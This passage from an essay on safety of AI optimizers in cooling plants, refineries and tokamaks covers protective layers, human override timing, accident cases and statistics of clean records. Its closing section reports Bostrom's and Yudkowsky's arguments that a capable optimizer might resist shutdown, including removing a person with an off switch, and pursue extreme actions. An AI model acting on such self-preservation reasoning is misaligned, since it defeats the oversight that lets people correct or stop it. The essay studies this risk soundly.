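AECL's first temporary fix for the Tyler error was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The company later proposed a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software. Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting each software flaw as it turned up did not make the machine safe, since "there will always be another bug". Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain,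 so physically separate backups are not necessarily independent.

### Leveson's objection

At Buncefield, a gauge and a switch failed. But as Leveson argued in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), many accidents now happen while all the parts work as designed, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw or the software follows requirements that were wrong for the situation. Adding protection against component failures does little to prevent such accidents, and risk estimates made by multiplying failure probabilities leave them out.

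Her example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

The two did react, producing gas and raising the pressure. The liquid level in a connected vessel also rose too high, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out. That also kept the gas from escaping. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

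According to Leveson, the protection system and relief devices worked as designed. An analyst might have calculated low probabilities of failure on demand for the situations the designers expected, but those figures would have been meaningless for a reaction they considered impossible. The plant's control system was also set up for normal operation and offered operators little help during the restart.

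Leveson's method, STPA, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts identify the constraints the whole system must satisfy, then ask how people, software, equipment and managers could together break them. She supports the method with a study of a fertilizer plant, where an experienced team using a conventional hazard review recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas-supply valve. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. The example shows that a careful review can miss an important interaction, but one plant cannot show how often this happens.

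Defenders of protective layers reasonably answer that LOPA calculates the frequency of scenarios that a hazard review has already identified, so a missing scenario is mainly a failure of the review. LOPA's rules also require the layers to be independent. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Hopkins (2023) offers a more general defence, replying to Leveson's criticism of the "Swiss cheese" model. The psychologist James Reason's model pictures defences as slices of cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up.

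Hopkins argues that Leveson wrongly treats Reason's model as a row of dominoes, in which each failure causes the next. In Reason's model, when one barrier fails, the next normally stops the accident, and the holes in the barriers often come from decisions managers made years earlier. Hopkins acknowledges that real barriers are often not fully independent, but doesn't blame the model for this.

He also says that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, not because something extremely improbable occurred. This supports using barriers but weakens confidence in the tiny risk figures LOPA produces. If a result of 5 in 10 million a year assumes working barriers, the chance that someone has disabled one or misunderstood the process may matter much more than the calculated risk.

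Leveson's objection seems especially important when a plant gets a new optimizer. The old hazard review covered how the plant used to run. A better optimizer may run it under combinations of conditions that the review did not cover, where the protection may interact with the process differently. LOPA remains useful for comparing known dangers, but the company should repeat the hazard review before relying on the old result.

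### When the protection causes the harm

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it.

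The basic layer formula leaves out harm of this kind. Suppose *f* demands a year would cause an accident without a protective function. If the function also activates falsely *s* times a year, and each false activation causes an accident with probability *h*, the new frequency is

$$f\times\text{PFD}+s\times h$$

This estimate for the reactor's trip leaves out the relief valve and assumes that 0.01 demands a year get past the operator. With a PFD of 0.005, one false trip every ten years and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a false trip causes an accident, the accident rate is 0.00005 + 0.0001 = 0.00015 a year. Without the trip it would be 0.01 a year, so the trip is well worth having, although false trips cause most of the remaining risk. If one false trip in five caused an accident, the rate would be about 0.02 a year, and the plant would be safer without the trip.

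Stopping the feed usually leaves a chemical plant in a fairly safe state, but an aircraft that has just taken off can't stop. At Moerdijk, closing the line to the flare protected against one danger but made another worse. Even a simple protective function therefore needs an action that is safe in the situations where it may act, including when its sensor is wrong.

None of these accidents involved a learned optimizer. People wrote the software in the Therac-25 and MCAS, and Buncefield's gauge only measured a level. The accidents are evidence of what happens when the envelope is missing, broken or wrong, but not of how often a learned optimizer would make dangerous demands on it.

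### Official guidance on AI

Government advice on AI in industrial plants also largely favours separation and backup. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance issued jointly by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and their counterparts in six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance deals mainly with machine learning, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents.

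Its firmest advice concerns reliability. AI can produce false information and may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone, so AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The reason about false information applies less directly to a small network that outputs valve settings, but the guidance has advice for such controllers too:

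- Companies should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them.
- AI-enabled processes should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with defined thresholds for doing so.
- Safety procedures should cover the new ways in which a plant can fail once it contains AI, including how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Contracts with suppliers should state when AI features can be switched off, and leave that control with the operator.

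The first item is hard to reconcile with the controllers that have worked best. Google removed human approval of each action from its cooling system, and nobody could approve the 10,000 commands a tokamak controller issues each second. The item calls for a limit rather than a ban, and people can still set the boundaries and choose when to hand over control. However, human involvement can't replace a shutdown system for fast equipment.

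The last item matters for products such as Yokogawa's new control system, though an off switch would not help if a single fault disabled both the AI and the ordinary control loops.

CISA also expects some plants to move from fixed alarm thresholds to software that recognizes more complicated faults. Such software might catch a dangerous combination of readings that each look normal, which a pressure trip would miss. But if it decides when to shut down the plant, it becomes part of the safety function and needs the evidence required for that role. HSE treats a control system as safety-related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard and, together with other measures, brings the overall risk to a tolerable level. An optimizer could therefore become safety-related because a company relies on it to reduce risk, even if its supplier sold it only to save energy.

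The standards for providing that evidence are less developed. CISA notes that current AI standards mostly address office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial plants. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI kept fully separate from it. A follow-up specification with requirements, TS 22440, was under development in 2025. Most optimizers in refineries and cooling plants seem to belong in the second group, because even an optimizer that cannot interfere with the shutdown system affects how often that system has to act.

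## Human override and its time limits

CISA's advice to keep the ability to return to conventional or manual control works only if someone notices the problem in time and has something safe to switch to. Cooling plants usually meet both conditions, and refineries sometimes do. During a tokamak shot, people are generally too slow to take over.

### Who can switch the optimizer off

Google's operators can leave AI control at any time. Gamble and Gao write that the site's conventional rules then take over, so the operators do not have to run the pumps and chillers by hand.

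Luo and colleagues explain that the conventional rules controlled each plant by default, and the building management system accepted BCOOLER's commands only after the system's operator had flipped a switch. Besides the automatic returns to the rules, the research team and Trane could each disable BCOOLER by hand, simply because they felt uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The stops also helped with debugging, because the team found some faults in the live data only by watching closely or noticing that BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

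Process operators can switch off MPC and run the unit on its ordinary control loops, as on the paper machine that Forbes and colleagues describe.

On the TCV tokamak, Degrave and colleagues compiled the table of targets into the same program as the network, so people could change the targets only between shots. They say a later version could easily accept new targets during a shot, which would let people change the goal but not check each voltage. On DIII-D, the network weights of one PACMAN controller are stored in the control system's user interface, so researchers can swap in a different model during a day of experiments without rebuilding the software.

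### The time a person needs

An operator can press an override button in a second but needs much longer to understand the state of the plant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who suddenly has to replace an automatic controller starts without that knowledge.

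Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that the right response depends on how fast the plant can fail. Manual shutdown can work if operators have several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For speeds in between, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking, but this takes frequent training on a realistic simulator.

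Dangers in a refinery can develop over minutes or within seconds. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, cites API guidelines for both cases. Under one, liquid in a typical vessel takes 2.5 to 5 minutes to rise from its normal level to the top of the gauge's range. Under another, a furnace that loses its flame can collect a dangerous amount of unburned fuel in less than 10 seconds.

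Plasma changes even faster. In *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's developers, says that even a very focused operator takes seconds to respond. PACMAN completes about 50 cycles per second.

| Event | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant drifts towards a limit | Usually minutes | Return control to the rules |
| Liquid rises in a process vessel | About 2.5 to 5 minutes before the gauge stops helping | Close the right valve, if the cause is clear |
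| Furnace loses its flame | Possibly under 10 seconds | Very little, so the fuel cut-off must be automatic |
| Tearing instability approaches on DIII-D | About 200 milliseconds of warning | Nothing in time |
| Stretched plasma on TCV drifts from 1 mm to 10 cm | About 3.3 milliseconds | Nothing in time |

Human override therefore protects a cooling plant directly, and it can protect a refinery against slower upsets. In a tokamak, people set goals and limits before the shot and can cancel the next one. ITER may change this a little, since its shots should last for minutes. An operator would then have time to respond to a slow drift, though not to a vertical instability.

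### Why automation makes taking over harder

Designers often automate a job because they consider operators slow or unreliable. The operators keep the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include handling abnormal situations. Bainbridge found this ironic because automation removes the easy parts of the job and can make the hard parts harder.

One reason is that manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned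 by running them manually, and that later generations would not have this experience.

Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring them to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, which nobody did at Buncefield.

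An operator also cannot check every option that an optimizer like BCOOLER compares before issuing each command. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and even experts can get that wrong, as Google's operators in Iowa did.

Bainbridge cited evidence both for and against manual control. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in the much busier setting of a cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

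Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the problem with case studies from three fields. It concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Case studies can show that a problem persists, but they don't measure how much skill operators lose or how often this causes accidents.

Modern cooling plants avoid part of the problem because their backup is also automatic. The operator has to recognise that the optimizer should stop, but does not need the skill to run the plant by hand. BCOOLER's trials also ran the backup every other day. A plant that used its optimizer continuously for years would have less reason to trust the backup's rules, especially if the equipment had changed.

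### The alarm flood at Toledo

Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation shows how an override can fail even when there seems to be enough time for it.

A leak that morning forced the refinery to shut down one unit, and the disturbance spread to others during the day. At 5:41 p.m. a control-room operator opened a valve to lower the level in an overfull drum. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was handling only vapour. The tower filled in about 14 minutes and overflowed into another drum, which normally held fuel gas for the furnaces and boilers.

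The second drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, but the operator did not radio colleagues outside until 6:17. The brothers tried to drain the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46, 36 minutes after the alarm.

Between 6:10 and 6:17, the operator's console received 55 alarms. Industry guidance calls more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes a flood, because an operator can't respond effectively to more than that. The console recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every 10 minutes, compared with fewer than 10 an hour on the previous day. In the worst 10 minutes of the evening shift, it recorded 281. The reactor example in the previous section assumed that an operator misses one alarm in ten, which would be very optimistic under these conditions.

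One operator, who recalled feeling overwhelmed as the alarms kept coming, said "almost everything's in manual." If that was the case, the operators were doing more of the control work themselves just when they had the least attention to spare.

A common industry target allows a console to be in alarm flood for up to 1 percent of the time, or about seven hours a month. Because the target is a monthly average, a plant could meet it even if all seven hours fell in a single shift.

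Draining the drum could not have solved the problem safely, because the closed drain to the flare system removed an estimated 9,800 barrels a day while naphtha was flowing towards the drum at more than 18,700. Somebody had to close the valve that the operator had opened at 5:41. In a very similar fault in 2019, the same tower overflowed into the same drum, and operators closed the valve before any naphtha reached the furnaces. The refinery added no automatic protection afterwards and did not effectively pass the lesson on to its control-room operators.

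Some of the refinery's procedures also gave every qualified operator full authority to shut a unit down, but one operator thought the evening's trouble was a "normal upset" that they could manage. The shift coordinator ordered the refinery shut down after learning that liquid had reached the furnaces, but by then it was too late.

Operators had often qualified for this console with little or no experience of handling upsets, and the refinery had no simulator for its main crude oil tower. This fits Bainbridge's account, though not perfectly, because the CSB does not list an optimizer among the causes and its findings suggest that some operators had never learned the relevant skills, rather than losing them to automation.

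CSB concluded that an interlock could have stopped the overflow by closing the feed valve when the tower's level rose too high. The designers may have deleted such an interlock from their plans in 2016. After the fire, the refinery automated the draining of the drum and limited how far the feed valve can open, which caps the flow at about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the closed drain can remove. The refinery also began tracking alarm floods in 10-minute periods, and CSB closed its recommendation on alarms.

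### What makes a handover safe

The backup must be able to run the plant from its present state. Even a perfect backup can take over too late. In the earlier tank example, this happens once the water is rising too fast for the valve to close in time.

There may also be no backup that can handle the state the optimizer has created. On TCV, a conventional controller handed the network a plasma with low elongation, which is fairly easy to control. Taking back control of two separate plasmas would be much harder. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably control them, but only after extensive development.

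The transfer itself should not jolt the equipment. Suppose the backup calculates a valve opening *u* from the present error *e* and a term *I* that accumulates past errors:

$$u=Ke+I$$

The optimizer has been holding the valve at 62 percent open, and *Ke* is 5. If the backup has been accumulating errors while disconnected, *I* might have reached 95, and the valve would jump fully open at the handover. Engineers prevent this by setting *I* to 62 − 5 = 57 at the handover. The backup's first command is then 62 percent, and it adjusts the valve from there.

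If 62 percent was the dangerous setting, a smooth transfer starts the backup at that same setting. Smooth transfer therefore suits an operator who has doubts about the optimizer, but an emergency calls for a trip that acts at once. The plant may also respond slowly whichever controller is running. For example, a backup that had to follow BCOOLER's limit on how often chillers could switch on and off might have to wait before restarting one that had just stopped.

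Finally, the operator needs a good reason to use the override. At a data centre, an operator in doubt loses only some energy savings by leaving AI control. Shutting down a refinery is expensive, and CSB points out that stopping work may require one employee to disagree with a group under stress. Operators can also use an override too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She recommended making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap.

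### The operator is missing from the optimizer's model

None of the published controllers in these cases appears to represent the person who can switch it off. BCOOLER's 12 actions set temperatures, a flow rate, a pressure difference and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps in use. Luo and colleagues describe its 50 inputs as sensor measurements such as temperatures, flows and whether equipment is on. The calculation does not predict whether someone will disable the controller or count any loss if they do, so nothing in it favours staying in control.

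The TCV network receives readings from 34 wire loops and 38 magnetic probes, 19 coil currents, one difference between currents, and the experimenters' numerical targets for the plasma. It returns 19 voltages. The targets are the only human input to the calculation. The closest thing to a shutdown was a training penalty, which was triggered when the simulated machine crossed an operating limit, not by a person's decision.

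MPC follows the same pattern. The experiment in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* used plasma measurements, hardware limits and target profiles to choose heating, torque and gas flow. In a refinery, an operator may change a limit or take a valve away from the controller. The standard MPC calculation treats this as a new fact about the plant, not as a decision that the controller's actions could influence. Google's system is harder to check because Gamble and Gao mention thousands of sensors but don't list its inputs.

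An optimizer of this kind cannot choose an action for its effect on the operator's decision, but it can still make that decision harder. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. If a chiller gradually loses capacity, an optimizer might shift the load to the others and keep the water at its target temperature. The operator would see normal readings until the remaining chillers reached their limit, and would then have to take over a plant with no spare capacity. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the process for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

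## Measuring what the optimizer and the envelope each contribute

An operator who sees normal readings, or an outsider who sees a clean safety record, can't tell whether the optimizer is choosing well, the envelope is catching its mistakes or the plant is easy to run. Developers have published little of the evidence that would help separate these explanations.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

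The most direct evidence would be how often each protective layer acted, measured as rejected commands, returns to the backup controller and trips per thousand hours of operation. As with safety filters, a high count would mean the envelope deserves much of the credit, but a low count would be ambiguous.

A swap test replaces the controller but keeps the same envelope. If a crude controller stays within the limits as often as the optimizer does, the optimizer is probably not what keeps the plant safe. A removal test takes away a layer of protection, preferably in simulation, while the same controller runs. Sorting near misses by cause also helps show whether trouble started with the optimizer's commands, a sensor, the equipment or a person.

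This is what developers and plant owners have published for the systems described so far:

| Evidence | Cooling | Tokamaks | MPC in process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of rejections, failovers and trips | None | None | Companies keep them internally |
| Same protections, different controller | BCOOLER against conventional rules; learned control against PID in a Chinese data centre | Learned control against PID, in windows of 100 milliseconds | None that compares safety |
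| Same controller, one layer removed | None | Vertical control loop switched off on DIII-D | A 1988 simulation with the supervisory routine turned off |
| Near misses by cause | None | Disruptions by physical cause on EXL-50U; one complete list of shots on TCV | Mostly internal |

The gaps in the top row are surprising because software that hands control to a backup can easily log the event. Gamble and Gao list failover and human override among Google's safety mechanisms without saying how often either happened. Luo and colleagues explain why BCOOLER could lose control of the plant but do not report how often it did.

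The DIII-D test is the best removal test on real equipment. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) showed that the network could work without a vertical control loop that acts five times as often. But the test was a single shot, and it removed a second controller, not the machine's protection.

The disruption figures from EXL-50U are less useful for dividing credit because they are grouped by physical cause. Xing and colleagues attribute most of the disruptions to loss of vertical control, 13 percent to radiation and 5 percent to locked modes, which are magnetic disturbances that stop rotating with the plasma. A plasma can drift into the wall because the controller was poor, the power supply had reached its maximum or no controller could have held it.

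### What the BCOOLER comparison shows

BCOOLER's trials come closest to a proper swap test on a real plant. For one of the two sites, Luo and colleagues plotted how often each controller satisfied each observation constraint, and the rates were comparable.

Suppose, to invent a figure, that both controllers broke a certain limit in 2 percent of hours. In that case, replacing the controller changed the energy bill but not the breach rate. Breaches probably stayed at 2 percent because of something both controllers shared, such as the building management system's checks, the local loops that held each setpoint, or a plant whose temperatures change slowly. So the result fits the view that the envelope or the plant does the most to limit breaches.

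It would also fit two equally competent controllers, since engineers had tuned the rules before the trial. Testing a deliberately bad controller, such as one that picked randomly among the permitted commands, could settle the question, but few building managers would agree to that. Google's server-floor team did something fairly close when it made random changes for three hours, though only within a safe range.

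BCOOLER saved energy without breaking limits noticeably more often than the conventional rules did, even though it pushed some readings right up to their limits, where a small error becomes a breach. But it might have been expected to break limits less often than the rules, because it checked every candidate action against the list of limits, while the rules predated the list. Some of the limits were also too tight for either controller, which would make the two breach rates look more alike than they should.

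The protections also differed somewhat. When BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than the agreed tolerance, the plant went back to the rules, but the rules had no fallback when they did badly. BCOOLER's rate therefore describes the optimizer together with its failover, and nobody can work out how the optimizer would have done alone without a count of failovers.

Luo and colleagues also had no time for ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what changes. Their results therefore can't show how much the uncertainty margin or the handwritten chiller rules contributed.

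The Chinese data centre provides a second, weaker comparison. Zhan and colleagues let their learned controller run four cooling units in one room from 17 June to 1 July 2024, then returned the same units to conventional PID control for two weeks. The cold aisles nearest those units stayed below 25 °C in both periods. In a separate two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the learned controller, so it apparently wasn't saving energy by letting them run closer to the temperature limit. But PID ran the room's other six units throughout, and two weeks below 25 °C under each controller can't show which is safer.

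### What a clean record can prove

If violations happen at random at a constant average rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

Doctors use the same shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if none of *n* patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. They recommend the shortcut for *n* above 30.

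Zhan and colleagues reported no violations in 2,000 hours. The upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015 per hour, which comes to about 13 violations in a year of continuous running. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record alone can't rule out some fairly bad controllers:

| True rate of violations | Chance of 2,000 clean hours |
|---|---|
| One a month | 6% |
| One every three months | 40% |
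| One a year | 80% |
| One every ten years | 98% |

For the two-week comparison with PID, the bound is 78 violations a year for each controller.

Serious accidents are much rarer than temperature violations, so measuring their rate takes much more operating experience. To show from operating experience alone that a plant has fewer than one accident in 10,000 years, its owner would need about 30,000 years without one. A thousand identical plants could collect that experience in 30 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes a similar calculation for systems that are allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single failure would take over a million years on average to appear with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

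These bounds assume that the controller, the plant and the mix of conditions stay the same, and that somebody notices every violation. Real trials break most of these assumptions. BCOOLER's networks changed daily, and the 2,000 hours in China combine runs in two rooms with different numbers of units under AI control. A faulty sensor can hide a violation, and a short trial can miss a rare heatwave.

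Some engineers object to the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, challenge the idea that software fails at random, as a worn-out pump does. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, but they point out that its surroundings supply those inputs unpredictably. This seems a good answer, but it means a failure rate applies only to a controller in particular surroundings. TCV's frozen network would receive different readings on another tokamak, so its record would not carry over, just as the Therac-20's did not carry over to the Therac-25.

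One advantage of slow plants is that a simulator can test their decisions much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing 30,000 years of decisions made every five minutes would take ten years on one computer, or about five weeks on a hundred. But the simulator would need to include the sensor faults and mistaken limits that might cause an accident, and BCOOLER's team had no accurate simulator.

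Tokamak experiments have too few trials for the rule of three to be accurate. With no failures in *n* trials, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang and colleagues report five successful plasma shutdowns in a row. Even if all five shots had been identical, the upper bound would be 45 percent.

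Besides drawing on operating experience, engineers know the physics, test components separately and inspect the software. Most of the confidence in a one-in-10,000-years figure has to come from these other sources.

### Splitting the credit on a logarithmic scale

Percentages of credit are hard to interpret when the effects of layers multiply, as in the layer-of-protection formula. The reactor vessel from the section on shutdown systems is an example. Its optimizer causes 0.1 demands a year, and the operator, trip and relief valve together fail to stop 5 in every million demands. For comparison, we assume that a crude controller would cause 10 demands a year and that every demand would become an accident without protection.

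Considered alone, the optimizer and the envelope each seem to account for nearly all of the reduction in accidents. The optimizer would cut accidents from 10 a year to 0.1, preventing 99 percent of them, and the envelope would cut them from 10 a year to 0.00005, preventing more than 99.99 percent.

Logarithms avoid this, because they turn factors that multiply into numbers that add:

$$\log_{10}\frac{f_{\text{crude}}}{f_{\text{accident}}}=\log_{10}\frac{f_{\text{crude}}}{f_{\text{optimizer}}}+\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{PFD}_{\text{total}}}$$

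$$7.3=2+5.3$$

Here *f*<sub>crude</sub> and *f*<sub>optimizer</sub> are the demands a year under each controller, *f*<sub>accident</sub> is the accident rate with both the optimizer and the envelope in place, and PFD<sub>total</sub> is 0.000005. With both, accidents are about 20 million times rarer than with neither, a reduction of 7.3 powers of ten. The optimizer contributes 2 of those powers, or 27 percent.

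That share depends on the controller chosen for comparison:

| Demands a year under the comparison controller | Powers of ten from the optimizer | From the envelope | Optimizer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.3 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.3 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.3 | 0% |
| 0.01 | −1 | 5.3 | −23% |

The plant is equally safe in every row. If breaches of limits indicate demands, BCOOLER's trial resembles the row with 0.1, because the optimizer did about as well as the controller it replaced. Its share might have been large if it had been compared with random settings instead.

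The envelope needs a baseline too. If the plant would have had a relief valve anyway, the remaining layers contribute 3.3 powers of ten instead of 5.3, and the optimizer's share in the top row rises to 38 percent. A company selling optimizers and a company selling shutdown systems could therefore choose different baselines and each quote a favourable, correctly calculated figure for the same plant.

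The sum also requires the layers to fail independently. Butler and Finelli doubt this even for programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job, because no practical experiment could confirm independence at very low failure rates. A second controller that checks the optimizer may therefore add less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

The task affects the split by changing the baseline. On an easy plant, even the crude controller places few demands on the envelope, so the optimizer has little to improve.

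### The case for a forgiving task

Results on a single machine can vary greatly with the task. Wang and colleagues cite a campaign on JET in which raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes raised the disruption rate from about 20 to 50 percent. On EXL-50U, according to Xing and colleagues, the usual PID control can typically hold a plasma to within millimetres when its edge rests against a solid surface, but plasmas with an X-point commonly keep oscillating by about 5 centimetres under the same type of control.

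A plant sometimes moves towards its target on its own. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a DIII-D shot in which a learned controller adjusted the heating beams and gas to make the plasma rotate at a target speed. About 5.2 seconds into the shot, the rotation moved back towards its target without any contribution from the controller. Scoring the controller only on distance from the target would have credited it with this change.

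Cooling a building is a forgiving task in most respects. The physics is well understood and changes slowly. BCOOLER needed to look only a short way ahead and could soon correct most mistakes. Its options were also fairly low-risk. At one site it could set each chiller only between 40 and 52 °F, and it had to choose at least one cooling tower and at least one pump for each water loop. It therefore could not switch everything off, which would have maximized its score.

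A small tokamak is forgiving in a different way, because failures do little damage. But keeping an elongated plasma in place is difficult, so accurate tracking is fairly strong evidence of a good controller, while the absence of damage is not. In cooling, even good tracking may be due in large part to the plant itself. Refineries often have slow dynamics too, but their failures can kill people, so an easy task explains less of their record.

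### What a good optimizer adds

A task's tolerance for error can't fully explain an optimizer's success, because Zhan and colleagues found that some optimizers failed on their test rig where others succeeded. In a plant with a shutdown system, each violation the optimizer avoids is also one less chance for that system to fail.

Allowing for uncertainty seems important. BCOOLER did so by penalizing actions on which its networks disagreed. Wang and colleagues learned to allow for it after losing a plasma. The shutdown path they had planned with reinforcement learning looked acceptable if the machine followed it exactly. In one shot, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan. The vertical instability then grew about ten times as fast, and the plasma ended in a vertical displacement.

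The team added random gap errors during training and planned a new path. A later shot had similar errors, but the instability barely changed, even though the plasma was more elongated, which normally makes it less stable. A separate physics calculation also found the new path more robust. The comparison covers only two shots, and the team had retrained its model on new data between them. Still, the machine was the same, so the better plan probably explains much of the improvement.

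The paths planned by reinforcement learning were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. If so, most of the benefit came from good prediction and relatively little from the search for the best action.

### Trials that never reach print

All these records come from trials that someone approved and then chose to publish, usually the developers. Zhan and colleagues kept competing algorithms out of the working data centre because those might lack "strong safety assurance", and they screened their own candidates before connecting one. This was responsible, but it means the 2,000 clean hours are evidence about a controller that had already passed several tests, not about learned controllers in general.

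Selective publication can further distort estimates of violation rates. Suppose 40 teams each test a controller for 2,000 hours, every controller breaks a limit four times a year on average, and only teams that record no violations publish. About 16 papers would appear, all reporting their results accurately. Pooling their 32,000 violation-free hours would give an upper bound of 0.8 violations a year, about a fifth of the true rate.

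Nobody knows how strong this effect is for industrial controllers. A review cited in Ullah and colleagues' survey of data-centre research found that under a quarter of studies on reinforcement learning for building climate control had reached a real building. Most of the rest probably stopped for lack of money or access, not because a controller was unsafe. Figures for rejections are rare, but about 22 percent of the retrained models in the car-factory software described earlier fail their tests before use.

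Reports of failed or withdrawn deployments are scarce. None of the cooling papers describes a controller that an operator removed for being unsafe. BCOOLER's experiment paused at one site for part of August, for unstated reasons, and Rawat found no lasting rollout after the two trials. Neither fact points to a safety problem. Luo and colleagues write that the engineering work for each new building would have to fall substantially before the system could be widely used, and the amount of work could be reason enough to stop.

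Failures are easier to find in fusion research, where losing a plasma is routine. Seo and colleagues described the disruption under their most cautious tearing controller. Degrave and colleagues gave no tally of failures, but Wang and colleagues listed all nine of their shots. The first reached its targets before disrupting, and its poor shape control led the team to an old software fault, which they spent two shots fixing. The next was the one that ended in a vertical displacement, and a later one lost beam power but shut down successfully.

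The complete list lets readers check how much the result depends on which shots are included. The plasmas ended with significantly less stored energy than those in five earlier shots, whether or not the two debugging shots were counted. The improvement in plasma current was statistically significant only when the debugging shots were excluded.

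## What these cases imply for more capable optimizers

The published trials all tested optimizers with narrow jobs, such as cooling a building or holding a plasma in place. Russell's remark about neglected variables is part of a larger argument about optimizers with far more ability and freedom. The strongest form of that argument is that building such an optimizer would probably end in disaster.

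### From an incomplete objective to disaster

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People cannot write an objective that covers everything they care about.
2. The harder a system optimizes an incomplete objective, the further its choices move from what people intended.
3. Limits and human oversight do not hold against a sufficiently capable optimizer.
4. Disaster is therefore the expected result of building one.

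Short versions of Russell's argument often leave out the claim about limits. Russell was writing about unconstrained variables, so the conclusion also needs a reason to think constraints would fail.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a more capable system would not automatically start to value what its objective leaves out. He also argued that some intermediate aims help with nearly every goal, including staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A system built only to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to remove threats to itself, which could include a person with an off switch.

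In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the best-scoring options can be extreme. *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he helped to write, describes a system that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed 99.9 percent of the time, but building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron raises this to 99.99 percent, so the system builds them. A modest target, such as the plasma shape in a tokamak, therefore does not by itself remove the pressure towards extremes.

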